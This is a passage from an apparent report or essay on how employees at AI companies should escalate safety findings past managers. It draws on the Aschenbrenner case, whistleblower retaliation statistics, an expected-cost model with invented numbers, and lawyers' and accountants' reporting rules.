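In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its most important secrets. In a June 2024 interview, he said that he first shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to a few board members after a serious security incident. According to him, the leadership was unhappy that the board had seen it, human resources gave him a formal warning, and the company later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

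OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagrees with his description of its security. In April 2024, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

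Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and office politics may also have contributed. Silicon UK described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who reportedly had a key role in the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman had regained his board seat the month before the dismissals were reported.

If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he told some of the leadership before he told the board, so he did not skip every tier below it. Executives who receive a memo first may still object to its going to the board, which can dismiss them. The case also shows how a dispute over confidential information can get mixed up with a safety report, as happened again when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026. Someone who writes to the board can't control how executives react, but can keep every related document inside the company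 unless a lawyer advises otherwise.

### What the retaliation figures can show

Whistleblower statistics seem to suggest that reporting inside a company is dangerous at any level. About 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first. AIWI says that the whistleblower had done so in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. It also cites Kohn et al. as finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI infers that raising a concern internally "may actually increase" the risk of retaliation.

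These shares don't show which route is riskier. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 900 of them internally and 100 only to a regulator, and companies retaliate against one in ten of each group. Of the 100 cases of retaliation, 90 will involve internal reports, even though both routes are equally risky. To compare the risks, a researcher would need to know how many people reported internally and came to no harm.

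The 75 per cent figure describes successful cases at the SEC, and the retaliation figures describe different groups of people, so combining them doesn't reliably measure the risk of reporting internally. An employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem had little reason to contact the SEC, so the internal reports that went best are largely missing from its cases. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers reported internally, and 90 per cent of those who suffered retaliation had done so, internal reporters would have three times the risk of other whistleblowers: (0.90 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.25) = 3. With 95 per cent, they would have more than six times the risk.

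Secrecy could also explain part of any real difference. A company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and a regulator may keep a whistleblower's identity from the employer. An engineer who needs her company to repair a filter has to tell someone there about the fault, though an anonymous channel may let her withhold her name.

The figures also combine every kind of internal report, so an engineer can't learn from them whether telling a vice-president is riskier than telling a team lead.

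### Managers' interest in overstating the costs

A manager who hears every finding first can decide which ones reach her boss. That gives her a reason to describe skipping a tier as slow, disloyal and bad for the engineer's career, whether or not it is. Friebel and Raith observe in *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), an earlier version of their paper, that when someone breaks the chain of command, the complaint often comes from the bypassed superior rather than the senior manager who received the message. If wasted senior time were the main problem, more of the complaints would probably come from senior managers.

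Of the drawbacks of escalating too high, delay is the hardest to dismiss as a manager's self-serving argument, because an engineer can count the handovers herself. But delay is an argument only against telling the higher tier alone. If she tells the team lead and the director at the same time, the team lead can start the repair without waiting for the director.

Escalating too high can also prevent a quiet fix that somebody close to the problem is willing and able to make. Telling the manager and the director at the same time doesn't fully remove this risk, since the director may still ask for briefings and lawyers. But the risk doesn't apply if the manager can't name a repair and a date.

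The claim that escalating too high damages an engineer's credibility deserves more scepticism. The evidence from tornado warnings is mixed, and an engineer can protect herself by stating how sure she is and attaching the logs. If a manager tells her she will look foolish in front of the vice-president, it is useful to ask which part of her evidence is weak.

Managers are responsible for any resentment they show when someone bypasses them. An engineer still has to allow for that resentment, because she may need the same team lead to repair the next fault, but a company has much less reason to accept it. If the company forbids staff to bypass their managers because managers would punish them, the managers most inclined to punish people get the most control over what reaches the top.

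Resentment and lost credibility also don't grow in proportion to the danger. An unnecessary email to a vice-president might annoy a team lead as much when it's about a crashing test script as when it's about an agent inside another company's network. That annoyance could easily do more harm than the crashing script, but it matters little if there is any real doubt that the team lead can stop the agent.

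## Choosing how high to start, with a worked example

A finder who doubts her team lead can compare the possible routes by estimating how many people the fault would harm under each. She will have to guess some of the numbers, so she can't use the comparison to decide exactly what to do. It is more useful for finding which guesses matter enough to check.

### A chatbot that gives wrong medicine doses

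Suppose an engineer discovers that a live chatbot gives wrong medicine doses to 20 users a day. This example uses only invented numbers and assumes that all of those users are harmed, although in reality some would ignore the advice.

If the engineer's manager acts on her report, which he does with probability *p*, he will fix the fault in two days. She gives him a commitment deadline of three days to name a plan. If he doesn't, she goes to the vice-president, who always gets the fault fixed but takes six days because she first has to find the right team and hear its account. Involving the vice-president also requires briefings, causes bad feeling and takes attention from other problems. In this example, those drawbacks together count as much as 30 harmed users.

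If the engineer starts with her manager and he acts, the chatbot harms 20 × 2 = 40 users. If he doesn't, the wrong doses continue for three days until the deadline and for six more while the vice-president deals with them. That harms 180 users, and the vice-president's involvement brings the total to 210. The expected cost of starting low is therefore

20[2*p* + 9(1 − *p*)] + 30(1 − *p*) = 210 − 170*p*

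Starting with the vice-president costs 20 × 6 + 30 = 150, whatever the manager is like.

If the manager has an 80 per cent chance of acting, starting low costs 74, about half as much as starting high. The two routes cost the same when *p* is 60/170, or about 0.35, so the engineer should skip her manager only if she thinks his chance of acting is lower than that. Few managers are that unlikely to act. In the earlier invented example, 670 of the 1,000 managers accepted a serious finding.

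### Changing one number at a time

The break-even probability, below which it is better to start high, has a simple formula. Let *D* be the deadline in days, *V* the vice-president's repair time, *m* the manager's repair time, *C* the cost of involving the vice-president, and *N* the number of users harmed each day. Then

break-even *p* = *D* / (*D* + *V* − *m* + *C*/*N*)

With the original numbers this is 3 / (3 + 6 − 2 + 1.5), or 0.35. A result above 1 means it is better to start with the vice-president even if the manager is certain to act. The table changes one thing at a time from the original example, except in the row that combines more users with a faster vice-president.

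| Change to the example | Cost of starting low | Cost of starting high | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 − 170*p* | 150 | 0.35 |
| The manager has half a day to name a plan | 160 − 120*p* | 150 | 0.08 |
| The manager needs 4 days for the repair | 210 − 130*p* | 150 | 0.46 |
| The vice-president needs 3 days | 150 − 110*p* | 90 | 0.55 |
| The fault harms 2,000 users a day | 18,030 − 14,030*p* | 12,030 | 0.43 |
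| 2,000 users a day, and the vice-president can switch the feature off in half a day | 7,030 − 3,030*p* | 1,030 | None: starting high always wins |
| A manager who fails to act also obstructs, at a cost of 500 | 710 − 670*p* | 150 | 0.84 |

Multiplying the number of people harmed by a hundred moves the break-even only from 0.35 to 0.43, because delay harms the extra people on both routes. The burden of involving the vice-president becomes trivial by comparison, but it was never the main reason to start low. Halving the vice-president's repair time moves the break-even more than the hundredfold increase does.

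Severity still greatly affects how bad a mistake would be. If *p* is 0.8, wrongly starting high is equivalent to harming 76 more users in the original example, and more than 5,000 more when the fault harms 2,000 a day. A severe finding justifies spending an hour checking who can act, unless too many people would be harmed in that hour.

The vice-president can switch the feature off, which changes the answer. A repair may take days, but switching the feature off stops the wrong doses while engineers work on it. Even with the original 20 users a day, telling a vice-president who can do this in half a day works as well as telling a manager who is certain to act, and better than telling one who might not. An engineer who looks only for someone to fix the fault may overlook her. The example ignores the correct answers that users lose while the feature is off.

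With a short deadline, the engineer can start with the manager without a good estimate of how far to trust him. If he has half a day to name a plan, she loses only half a day if he is unhelpful, so she should start with him unless she is almost sure he will fail. The deadline applies only to the plan, so he still has two days to make the repair.

A deadline can also be too short. At *p* = 0.8, cutting it from three days to half a day lowers the expected cost from 74 to 64. But if a quarter of the managers who would have acted miss the shorter deadline because they are in meetings or asleep, the expected cost rises to 88. The engineer should check that her manager has seen the message before she starts counting the time.

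She also has to decide what counts as a plan, and could use the US securities rules for lawyers as a model. When a lawyer reports evidence of a serious violation at a listed company, the company's response is appropriate under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) if, for example, it has taken suitable steps to stop any continuing violation, prevent future ones and remedy past ones. A similar plan for the chatbot, unlike a promise to look into the problem, would block the wrong answers, test the repair before restoring answers about doses, and warn users who had already been given a wrong dose by the chatbot.

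A manager may also propose a good plan and not carry it out. Suppose he promises a repair within the half-day deadline, and the engineer finds on the second day that the doses are still wrong. If she then goes to the vice-president, the total comes to 190, and the break-even becomes 0.27 instead of 0.08. The short deadline still helps only if she reruns the tests on the day he promised to finish.

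Obstruction affects the break-even more than anything except an off switch. The 500 could represent a manager who deletes the logs, so that the vice-president's team needs another 25 days to reproduce the fault. Slowness has a much smaller effect. If the manager takes six days, as long as the vice-president, the break-even is 0.67, compared with 0.84 for obstruction.

The figure of 0.84 holds only if every manager who fails to act also obstructs, which is far too pessimistic an assumption for an ordinary manager. In the earlier example, about 14 per cent of the managers who rejected a finding were inclined to bury it. If only that share obstructed, the average loss from obstruction would be 70 and the break-even would be 0.54. The engineer therefore needs specific evidence, such as an earlier order to delete test results, before she treats obstruction as likely.

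### Telling the manager and the vice-president together

The engineer can also give parallel notice. The vice-president's involvement then costs 30 in every case. If the manager acts, the fault harms 40 users and the total is 70. If he doesn't, the vice-president has already started, so the total is 150, the same as if the engineer had gone to her alone. The expected cost is

70*p* + 150(1 − *p*) = 150 − 80*p*

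When *p* is below about 0.67, this is lower than the cost of starting with the manager. It is also never higher than the cost of telling only the vice-president, because the manager may fix the fault while the vice-president is still finding out about it.

| Chance that the manager acts | Manager first | Both together | Vice-president first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176 | 134 | 150 |
| 50% | 125 | 110 | 150 |
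| 80% | 74 | 86 | 150 |
| 100% | 40 | 70 | 150 |

Parallel notice is especially useful when the engineer has little idea what *p* is. It is at most 30 worse than the best alternative, which happens when the manager was certain to act. Starting with the manager can be up to 60 worse, and starting with the vice-president up to 110 worse.

Telling both at once has less of an advantage if the vice-president gets in the manager's way. If her questions delay his repair by one day, telling both is better than starting with him only when *p* is below 0.55. A shorter deadline also reduces the need to tell both. If the manager has only half a day to name a plan, starting with him is better unless *p* is below 0.25.

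Copying in a senior person can also damage trust. Cambridge Judge Business School (2017) described research on more than 900 office workers in the United States, Britain, China and the Netherlands. The more often people copied a supervisor into emails to co-workers, the less trusted those co-workers felt. *Transparency and Control in Email Communication* (Haesevoets, de Cremer and colleagues, 2019) found that people regard copying in a supervisor as unethical when they experience it as a means of control.

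Both findings concern emails between co-workers, and the first is about copying someone in repeatedly. An engineer who copies in the vice-president once, about a fault that could poison somebody, gives her manager less reason to feel watched than one who does it every week. She should still copy the vice-president in openly, because the University of Cambridge's *Why and how email communication undermines trust in teams and organizations* reports that people find an open copy more acceptable than a blind one, which hides the extra recipient.

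Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, a securities lawyer who learns of a material violation must first report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive, according to Compliance Week. The lawyer can include the chief executive without showing that the chief legal officer is untrustworthy. But both recipients are near the top of the company, so the rule is a weaker precedent for an engineer who includes someone above her team lead.

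Telling the manager and the vice-president at the same time is riskier when the manager might obstruct. If he won't obstruct once the vice-president knows, telling both has a lower expected loss than starting with him unless *p* is above about 0.95. But if he would obstruct anyway, with the same loss of 500, telling both is never the best choice. It is then better to leave him out or, if he is very likely to act, to start with him alone.

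Economic theory doesn't settle which of these will happen. *Stovepiping* (Gailmard and Patty, 2013) models a decision-maker who depends on an agent for information but can also hear from an outsider, whose information is unfiltered but of lower quality. The agent may pass on more than he otherwise would because the outsider's information is worse than his own. A manager in that position might send the vice-president the full test results to keep her from relying on the engineer's rough account. In other cases the agent destroys information, leaving no basis for changing policy, so the engineer has one more reason to save her evidence first.

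### Where the arithmetic becomes unreliable

The engineer can only guess *p*, and with these numbers guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high. If she thinks her manager has a 50 per cent chance of acting and it is really 20 per cent, starting with him instead of the vice-president adds 26 to the loss. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent and it is really 80, starting with the vice-president instead of him adds 76. If there is a real possibility of obstruction, guessing too high does more damage.

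The example also assumes that the fault is real. Suppose there is only an even chance that it is, and that her manager would quickly explain if it wasn't. The expected loss from starting with him halves, to 105 − 85*p*. The expected number of users harmed while the vice-president works also halves, but involving her still adds 30, so the expected loss from starting with her is 90. The break-even value of *p* falls to 0.18. This is a good reason to take an uncertain finding first to somebody who knows the system, as long as that person has no motive to explain it away.

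The vice-president may also fail to get the fault fixed. Suppose that this happens one time in five, and that the chief executive then needs another six days and involving him costs another 30. The break-even falls from 0.35 to 0.30, because the engineer doesn't need the vice-president at all if the manager succeeds. If the manager and the vice-president would both fail because their bonuses depend on the launch, the engineer gains little by choosing between them. She needs someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it, and the example includes no such person.

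Senior people can also fail by holding on to decisions they don't understand. Dessein and Holden (2021) model organisations in which people enjoy making decisions. This enjoyment makes subordinates' decisions more biased and can lead superiors who lack information to refuse to delegate, a problem that is especially severe at the top. A vice-president who insists on approving every change to the dose filter could be slower than a mediocre team lead.

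Averages become useless for the largest harms. If an agent is inside a hospital's network, the engineer might put the chance that it disrupts the care of 100,000 patients at one in 100 or one in 1,000. She has no good way to choose between those figures, which give averages of 1,000 and 100 patients, and the choice could determine which route looks best. For such a finding, she should act on its critical grade without trying to calculate a break-even.

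### Why organisations pass problems upward

The economist Luis Garicano gives a reason for starting low that doesn't depend on loyalty to managers. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000), he assumes that matching a problem with someone who knows how to solve it takes time and effort. A sensible organisation then has its front-line workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists in rarer or harder ones.

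This avoids the queue that forms when every finding goes to the top. If a company finds 100 faults a week and team leads can fix 90 of them, a vice-president who spends half an hour on each fault needs five hours for the other ten, instead of 50 hours for all of them. She also spends those five hours on the faults where her knowledge or authority is most useful.

Garicano's reasoning supports starting low when the finder doesn't know who can solve the problem. If she already knows that only another team's director can restore the dose filter, she doesn't have to search for the right person, and going through her own team lead would only be a courtesy.

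The theory has some support from data, though not from safety reports. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg survey research that applies it to wages, firm growth and international trade. They call the empirical work nascent but say it has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

In this kind of hierarchy, people pass a problem up when they don't know how to solve it. But a manager who understands that the doses are wrong and wants to protect a launch date won't pass the problem on. Friebel and Raith also consider conflicts of interest, but they base their case for a chain of command on managers' fear that subordinates will replace them.

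In *Whistleblowing* (2008), the political scientist Michael Ting examined when bypassing a manager improves decisions. In his model, a government agency employee's effort determines how good a project is. A manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can reveal the project's quality to a politician outside the agency, who can overrule the manager. The employee and the politician both want only good projects approved.

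Whether the politician gains from protecting such employees depends on what the manager prefers. If he leans towards rejecting projects, protection always helps, because it stops him from suppressing the employees' effort. If he leans towards approving them, the politician still learns about bad projects from employees who speak up, but protection can also weaken the manager's ability to make employees work hard. If that loss is larger than the gain, the politician may do best to ban whistleblowing.

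This is an awkward result for AI safety, because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch leans towards approving it. But it is a poor reason for an engineer to stay silent. Ting asks what rule the politician should set when the rule will affect how hard employees work. By the time an engineer finds wrong doses in a live chatbot, she and her colleagues have already done that work, and keeping quiet won't improve it. Many findings also come from testers who didn't build the product, so protecting them may do little to reduce the effort of the people who did. The bypass Ting studies also goes outside the organisation, whereas a vice-president can overrule a team lead without any outsider learning of the fault.

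AI companies also have managers who lean towards rejection. A team lead might turn down every proposed safety repair because repairs take time from new features. If we treat the repair as the project in Ting's model, the model supports letting engineers go over the lead's head, because they would otherwise have little reason to put effort into designing repairs he will refuse.

Skipping a tier of management can become less effective if it is done too often. In *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy* (2014), Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a whistleblower who can, at some burden to themselves, tell a higher court that a lower court isn't complying with its rulings. Whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare. It can make lower courts more compliant, but past a certain point it makes them less compliant. Courts differ from companies in many ways, but a vice-president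 who receives one report a year directly from an engineer has more reason to read it closely than one who receives a report every week.

### A starting tier for each combination of harm and trust

The table below uses these arguments to suggest how high to start for each grade of finding. The grades come from the earlier rating of findings, with the high grade split by whether the system is already in use. Nobody has tested the table, and its boundaries are in words because the numerical ones came from invented figures.

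An engineer who trusts her manager would report the chatbot's wrong medicine doses to him and ask for a plan within half a day. If she seriously doubted he would act, she would tell him and the vice-president together. If he had no control over the chatbot, she would go to the lowest tier of management that did and let him know.

| Harm | The manager will probably act | Real doubt that the manager will act | The manager has no authority over the fault | Specific evidence that the manager would obstruct |
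|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: nobody outside the team suffers | The fault's owner, or the manager | The manager, with a deadline of about a week | The fault's owner, in whichever team | The next tier up, without urgency |
| High, before launch | The manager, with a deadline well before the launch | Parallel notice to the manager and the lowest tier that can hold the launch | The lowest tier that can hold the launch | The lowest uninvolved tier that can hold the launch |
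| High, in a live system | The manager, with a plan due within hours | Parallel notice to the manager and the lowest tier that can switch the feature off | The lowest tier that can switch the feature off | The lowest uninvolved tier that can switch the feature off |
| Critical: spreading within hours, or impossible to undo | Whoever can stop the system at once, with the manager, senior staff and lawyers told the same day | The same | The same | Someone else who can stop the system at once, then senior staff and lawyers, without warning the manager |

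## When to skip a tier

An employee who bypasses her manager to report a safety finding needs a reason she could defend to him afterwards. AI companies' published policies give little guidance on which reasons are good enough. Lawyers and accountants are subject to written rules about this, because both can discover wrongdoing by the people they answer to. Those rules mostly deal with violations of law, so they need some adjusting for findings that don't involve one.

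### What lawyers and accountants must do

Under the SEC rule described earlier, a lawyer first reports a suspected violation to the chief legal officer, with or without the chief executive. If she gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must report it to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A lawyer who "reasonably believes that it would be futile" to tell the two officers may go straight to those directors. A junior lawyer can comply by telling her supervising lawyer, and may report higher herself if she reasonably believes he has failed to comply with the rule.

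The shortcut was still in the SEC's rule in May 2025. But in June 2022, *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) noted that in the rule's 19 years, the SEC had never brought a case over a failure to report up the ladder. So by then, no SEC enforcement case had shown how much evidence of futility is enough.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which US states adapt, covers lawyers for any organisation. The version Matthews and Rossi reprint in *Materials for PLR Presentation* requires a lawyer to act if she knows that someone in the organisation is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the organisation substantially. Normally she must "refer the matter to higher authority", and if the circumstances warrant it, to the organisation's highest authority.

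State comments on the rule differ over how much justification a lawyer needs to go past the person responsible. North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* treats referral upward as normal, and says it may be necessary even before she has spoken to that person if the matter is serious or urgent enough. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.13* also allows for serious matters, but adds that "clear justification should exist" for going over the head of the person normally responsible. The Kansas approach suits an uncertain or modest finding, which the manager may be able to explain quickly, while the North Carolina approach is better when a fault is already hurting people.

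Accountants have a simpler rule. Under the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), an accountant inside a company who identifies or suspects a breach of law tells her immediate superior. If the superior "appears to be involved in the matter", she tells the next higher level instead.

The code's condition for skipping a supervisor is that the supervisor "appears" to be involved. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the accountants' international federation, paraphrases this as whether the supervisor "was involved". Taken literally, that would require an accountant to establish her boss's guilt before she could report to anyone else. The code's much lower bar is reasonable because a mistake only brings in one extra tier of management.

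The accountants' code is also the closer model for AI findings because it covers harm to the general public, whereas Rule 1.13 concerns injury to the organisation. A chatbot could poison several users without doing its maker much financial damage. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) is examining the accountants' rules, so they may change.

### De George's criteria and the case against exhaustion

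The business ethicist Richard De George set stricter conditions for taking a safety problem to the public. A person may do so if the product will seriously harm people and she has told her superiors, then exhausted the channels inside the company. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version for engineers in which those channels include the board. De George thought an engineer had a moral obligation to go public only if she also had documents that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity would prevent the harm. TU Delft gives its students a version in which an engineer must tell her immediate superior and conclude that he "will do nothing effective" before she goes further.

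Exhausting every channel takes time. If a team lead, a director, a vice-president and a chief executive each get three days to respond, the finding reaches the board after 12 days. A chatbot that harms 20 users a day would have harmed 240 people by then. Reporting to each of these people may also warn the one who caused the problem. According to EBSCO's overview of business misconduct, experts generally agree that whistleblowers should start inside the company. But the overview makes exceptions for immediate danger and for cases where an internal report would give the employer an opening.

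Short deadlines answer only part of this objection to De George. With half a day per tier, four tiers take two days instead of 12, but the warning still reaches more people with every tier. Working through the channels may also expose a mistake in the finding before it becomes public.

The better defence is that De George was writing about going outside the company. A company that learns of a fault from a newspaper has lost the chance to correct the report or protect its trade secrets. If an engineer goes past her team lead to a vice-president, the company can still do both, so there is much less reason to make her try every tier first. Someone could accept De George's conditions for talking to the press and still think this engineer acted properly.

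Requiring a finder to exhaust every tier is too strict for reporting inside the company, because it would sometimes oblige her to alert the person best placed to destroy her evidence. But De George is still right to demand a reason at each step. Evidence that a team lead buried a finding doesn't show that the director would, so a finder who wants to skip both needs a reason for each.

### Six grounds and the evidence for them

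The clearest reason to skip a manager is that he helped cause the fault. A change log showing that he wrote or approved the faulty code is enough, as is a message in which he told the team to drop a required test. Managing the team that made the mistake is not enough, because every finding would then skip a tier. A bonus that depends on the launch gives him a conflict of interest but doesn't show that he helped cause the fault, so it supports notifying him and the next tier at the same time.

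Accountants and lawyers have different standards for a manager who made an honest mistake. IESBA counts unintentional breaches, so an innocent superior can still be "involved". The North Carolina State Bar says a lawyer may reasonably stop at asking for reconsideration if someone innocently misunderstood the law and then accepts her advice. For an AI finding, the right approach depends on what remains to be decided. If the mistake only needs to be repaired, the manager who made it is often the best person to do so. But he shouldn't be the only one to decide whether released models relied on his faulty work.

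Imminent harm is a reason to skip a manager who can't stop it in time. The finder can check this by estimating when the fault will next hurt someone and when the manager could realistically act. If an agent is inside another company's network and the manager is on a plane for six hours, the manager clearly can't act in time. If a model with an equally dangerous fault launches in two months, there is plenty of time to tell the manager. Severity is a good reason to tell a higher tier at once, but not to leave out a manager who could stop the harm.

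IESBA's code for accountants allows a senior accountant to go immediately to an outside authority about an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm. Even then, she must first consider whether it would be appropriate to discuss the matter with management or the board. This takes little time, and she may realise that someone inside the company can stop the breach.

Reporting to the same manager again can be futile if he has a record of burying findings. Good evidence would be that he understood an earlier finding and closed it without giving a reason, or that he removed the dangerous result from a report. The finder should check whether the old fault is still there, because the manager may have fixed it without telling anyone. One rejection is rarely enough evidence, but rejections of several separate findings are much stronger. A colleague's account of the manager burying a finding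 is a reason to check the issue tracker, where the closed reports may show what happened.

The risk that someone will destroy evidence is a reason to skip a tier if the finder can point to something specific, such as an order to delete test results or records that disappeared after an earlier complaint. If a system automatically deletes its logs after 30 days, the finder can save them instead. Even when a manager might destroy evidence, keeping a complete copy somewhere in the company that he can't reach may remove this reason for skipping him, though he could still put pressure on witnesses.

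The least accusatory reason to skip a manager is that he lacks the authority to act on the finding. Access settings or a record of who approved the last change will usually show this. But a manager who needs permission may be able to get it with one phone call, so the finder should ask him first. If another team owns the system, going to that team's manager is mostly a matter of sending the finding to the right person.

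The last ground for skipping a tier is that a law or company policy names a higher recipient. Lawyers covered by the SEC rule can go straight to the chief legal officer because the rule names that officer as a recipient. At Anthropic, reports of suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or another senior leader, so a researcher doesn't need a complaint about her team lead to use that route. She does need to check that the policy covers her finding, because if no policy names a recipient for it, she needs one of the other grounds to skip her lead.

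### Dislike, impatience and lost arguments

Finders can mistake their feelings about a manager for evidence about him. *The Sound of Silence*, a review of whistleblowing research from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, calls the line between a proper report and an exaggerated one "thin and fuzzy". One reason is that people judge a report partly by the whistleblower's motives. Motives are a poor test for the finder too, since a finder can dislike a manager who really is hiding a fault.

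It is more useful to ask whether she would skip a manager she liked if he had done the same things. Similarly, IESBA asks senior accountants who are considering further action to think about how a reasonable and informed outsider would view it. The code's examples of why an accountant might lose confidence in her superiors are also about conduct, such as taking part in a breach or failing to make a legally required report of one to the authorities.

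A manager's delay justifies skipping a tier only if it is doing harm that the manager can't or won't prevent. If a chatbot is recommending fatal doses, two hours without a reply is reason to call someone else, whereas two days without a reply about a test script is only an annoyance.

A lost argument is harder to classify. According to the North Carolina State Bar's comment, lawyers must ordinarily accept the organisation's decisions "even if their utility or prudence is doubtful", including decisions that carry serious risk, so a lawyer who loses an argument about whether a plan is wise stops there. But she has to take the matter higher if someone persists in breaking the law against her advice.

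That division is too strict for a safety researcher. Lawyers defer on operational risk partly because it isn't their subject, but judging a model's risk may be the researcher's whole job. The earlier test for a disagreement, whether the decision-maker had the facts, suits her better. If her lead saw all 50 test conversations and judged the risk acceptable, she has a disagreement with him. If he decided before the tests had finished, she has new evidence, and he should normally see it first.

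Between asking again and going higher, a lawyer in Texas may advise the organisation to get a separate legal opinion, under the rule reproduced in Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Representing Organizations and Reporting Client Problems*. A researcher could similarly ask an evaluator from another team to repeat the test. If the evaluator agrees with the lead, the researcher may avoid an embarrassing meeting with the director. If not, the director will have two people's results to consider.

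### The lowest tier that is able and free to act

When there is good reason to skip the team lead at an AI company, the finding should go to the lowest tier that is both able and free to act, not automatically to the chief executive. The accountants' rule likewise moves a matter up by one level, and the lawyers' rules reserve the highest authority for circumstances that warrant it. *Alaska R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.13* requires lawyers in Alaska to choose measures that "minimize disruption of the organization".

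A tier can act on a finding if it has the authority to order the necessary step. If a live chatbot is giving wrong medicine doses, that step may be switching off a feature.

Freedom to act is harder to define, because almost every senior person at an AI company gains something from a successful launch. If any financial interest disqualified a manager, a finder could report only to outside directors. A more workable standard is that the recipient took no part in the fault, doesn't answer to anyone who did, and has no unusually large stake in the decision. A vice-president who holds shares like everyone else would normally meet this standard, but one who personally promised customers a Friday launch would not if the finding might delay it.

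A more independent recipient can have less power to act. In its announcement of the lawyers' rule, the SEC (2003) described a special board committee that companies may set up to receive reports. It must have at least three directors, none of whom may work for the company. The SEC rejected a request to admit directors who were employees. But it also changed its draft so that the committee could only recommend a response, not compel the company to adopt it. If the company ignores the recommendation in any material way, the committee can notify the SEC.

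Similarly, an AI company's compliance office may be independent of the launch team but have no control over the model. If people are already at risk, the finder should contact both the compliance office and someone who can stop the system. These recipients may be at different levels of the company. An on-call engineer could restrict the chatbot that night while a director looks into why the team lead ignored the fault.

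If the next tier up is also involved, the finder keeps going until she reaches one that isn't. SB 53 addresses this problem at the top by letting companies withhold required reports from accused officers and directors. If nobody in management is free to act, the outside directors may be the lowest suitable tier.

### Whether to tell the skipped manager

The manager should usually know that his tier has been skipped. He may have an explanation, and he may have to fix the problem. He will probably find out anyway once the director starts asking questions, and secrecy will then make an ordinary safety report look like a campaign against him.

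The SEC's rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, also favours openness. When the special board committee receives a report, it must inform the chief legal officer and the chief executive, unless the lawyer bypassed them because telling them would have been futile. A lawyer who gets no appropriate response must explain her reasons to the officers and directors she reported to, so the officers who failed to act hear her criticism directly.

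The law sometimes forbids telling the person concerned. IESBA gives money-laundering legislation as an example and requires accountants to find out whether such a ban applies. For AI findings, the more likely reasons for secrecy are a request for silence from an investigator, or specific evidence that the manager would destroy records, pressure witnesses or punish the finder. Expecting an awkward conversation does not justify secrecy.

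If the danger is retaliation, the finder may only need to keep her name from the manager, who can still be told that the filter is broken. This works less well in a team of four if only one person ran the test.

The skipped manager should also be told eventually. The finder can ask the higher tier to decide when, since it can secure the records first and the finder may be too close to the dispute to judge. Each recipient in the table is the lowest one that fits.

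| Ground | Whom to tell | When the manager should hear |
|---|---|---|
| The manager had a hand in the fault | The first tier up that took no part in it | At the same time if the mistake looks innocent; otherwise when the recipient decides |
| Harm will come before the manager can act | Whoever can stop the system | At the same time, even if he can't reply |
| The manager buried earlier findings | The first tier up that didn't help to bury them | At the same time, unless he might obstruct the repair |
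| Someone may destroy evidence | The first uninvolved tier that can secure it | Once the evidence is safe |
| The manager lacks authority | The lowest tier that controls the system | Before or at the same time |
| A law or policy names someone higher | The named person, or the alternative if that person is involved | At the same time, unless the law or policy restricts it |

### A faulty test and a slow team lead

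Suppose an evaluator discovers that a safety test passes every model. The test is meant to check whether a model will explain how to make a toxic gas, but a coding error makes it count every answer as a refusal. Two released models passed it. According to the change log, her team lead wrote the test last year, and nothing suggests that he knew about the error.

The lead can correct the code in an hour, and nobody else understands it as well. But someone also has to decide whether to restrict the two models until the team has retested them, and if the lead made that decision, he would be judging the consequences of his own mistake. The evaluator should tell the lead and the director who can restrict the models at the same time, so that the lead can start on the repair while the director decides.

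If she then finds a March message in which the lead told a colleague that the test "passes everything" and asked him to keep quiet about it, she has evidence that the lead knew. She should save the message on a company system that the lead doesn't control and take it to the director alone. If the director had approved the releases after reading the same message, she would need to go to the vice-president.

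Suppose another evaluator finds that a filter misses slang questions about drug doses. The model launches in three weeks. Her lead promised to look at the filter by Wednesday, and on Thursday he still hasn't. He has the access he needs, and he fixed all five faults she reported last year, though usually a few days late.

She has no good reason to skip him. In the earlier worked example, doubling the manager's repair time raised the break-even trust only modestly, and this lead's record of five repairs out of five suggests he is well above it. She should give him a firm deadline next week. If he misses it, she can go to the director without skipping anyone, because the lead will already have had the finding.

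If the model were already live and giving users dangerous dosing advice that evening, she couldn't wait until next week. She should call the lead and, if he didn't answer, contact whoever can switch off answers about drugs and send the lead the same message. He would be as trustworthy as before, but users could be hurt before he read it.

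## Making the escalation and following it up

To get a decision from the tier she has chosen, the finder should confirm the finding, write it up on one page, send it to a named person with a commitment deadline, record the answers, and go up one tier if the deadline passes. The evidence for parts of this procedure comes from aviation, surgery and corporate hotlines, not from AI companies.

### Confirming the finding and writing it down

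If there is time, one colleague should try to reproduce the fault before the finder sends anything. The best choice is someone who can run the test and had no part in causing it. If users are already at risk, the finder should send the warning first and add her colleague's result when it arrives.

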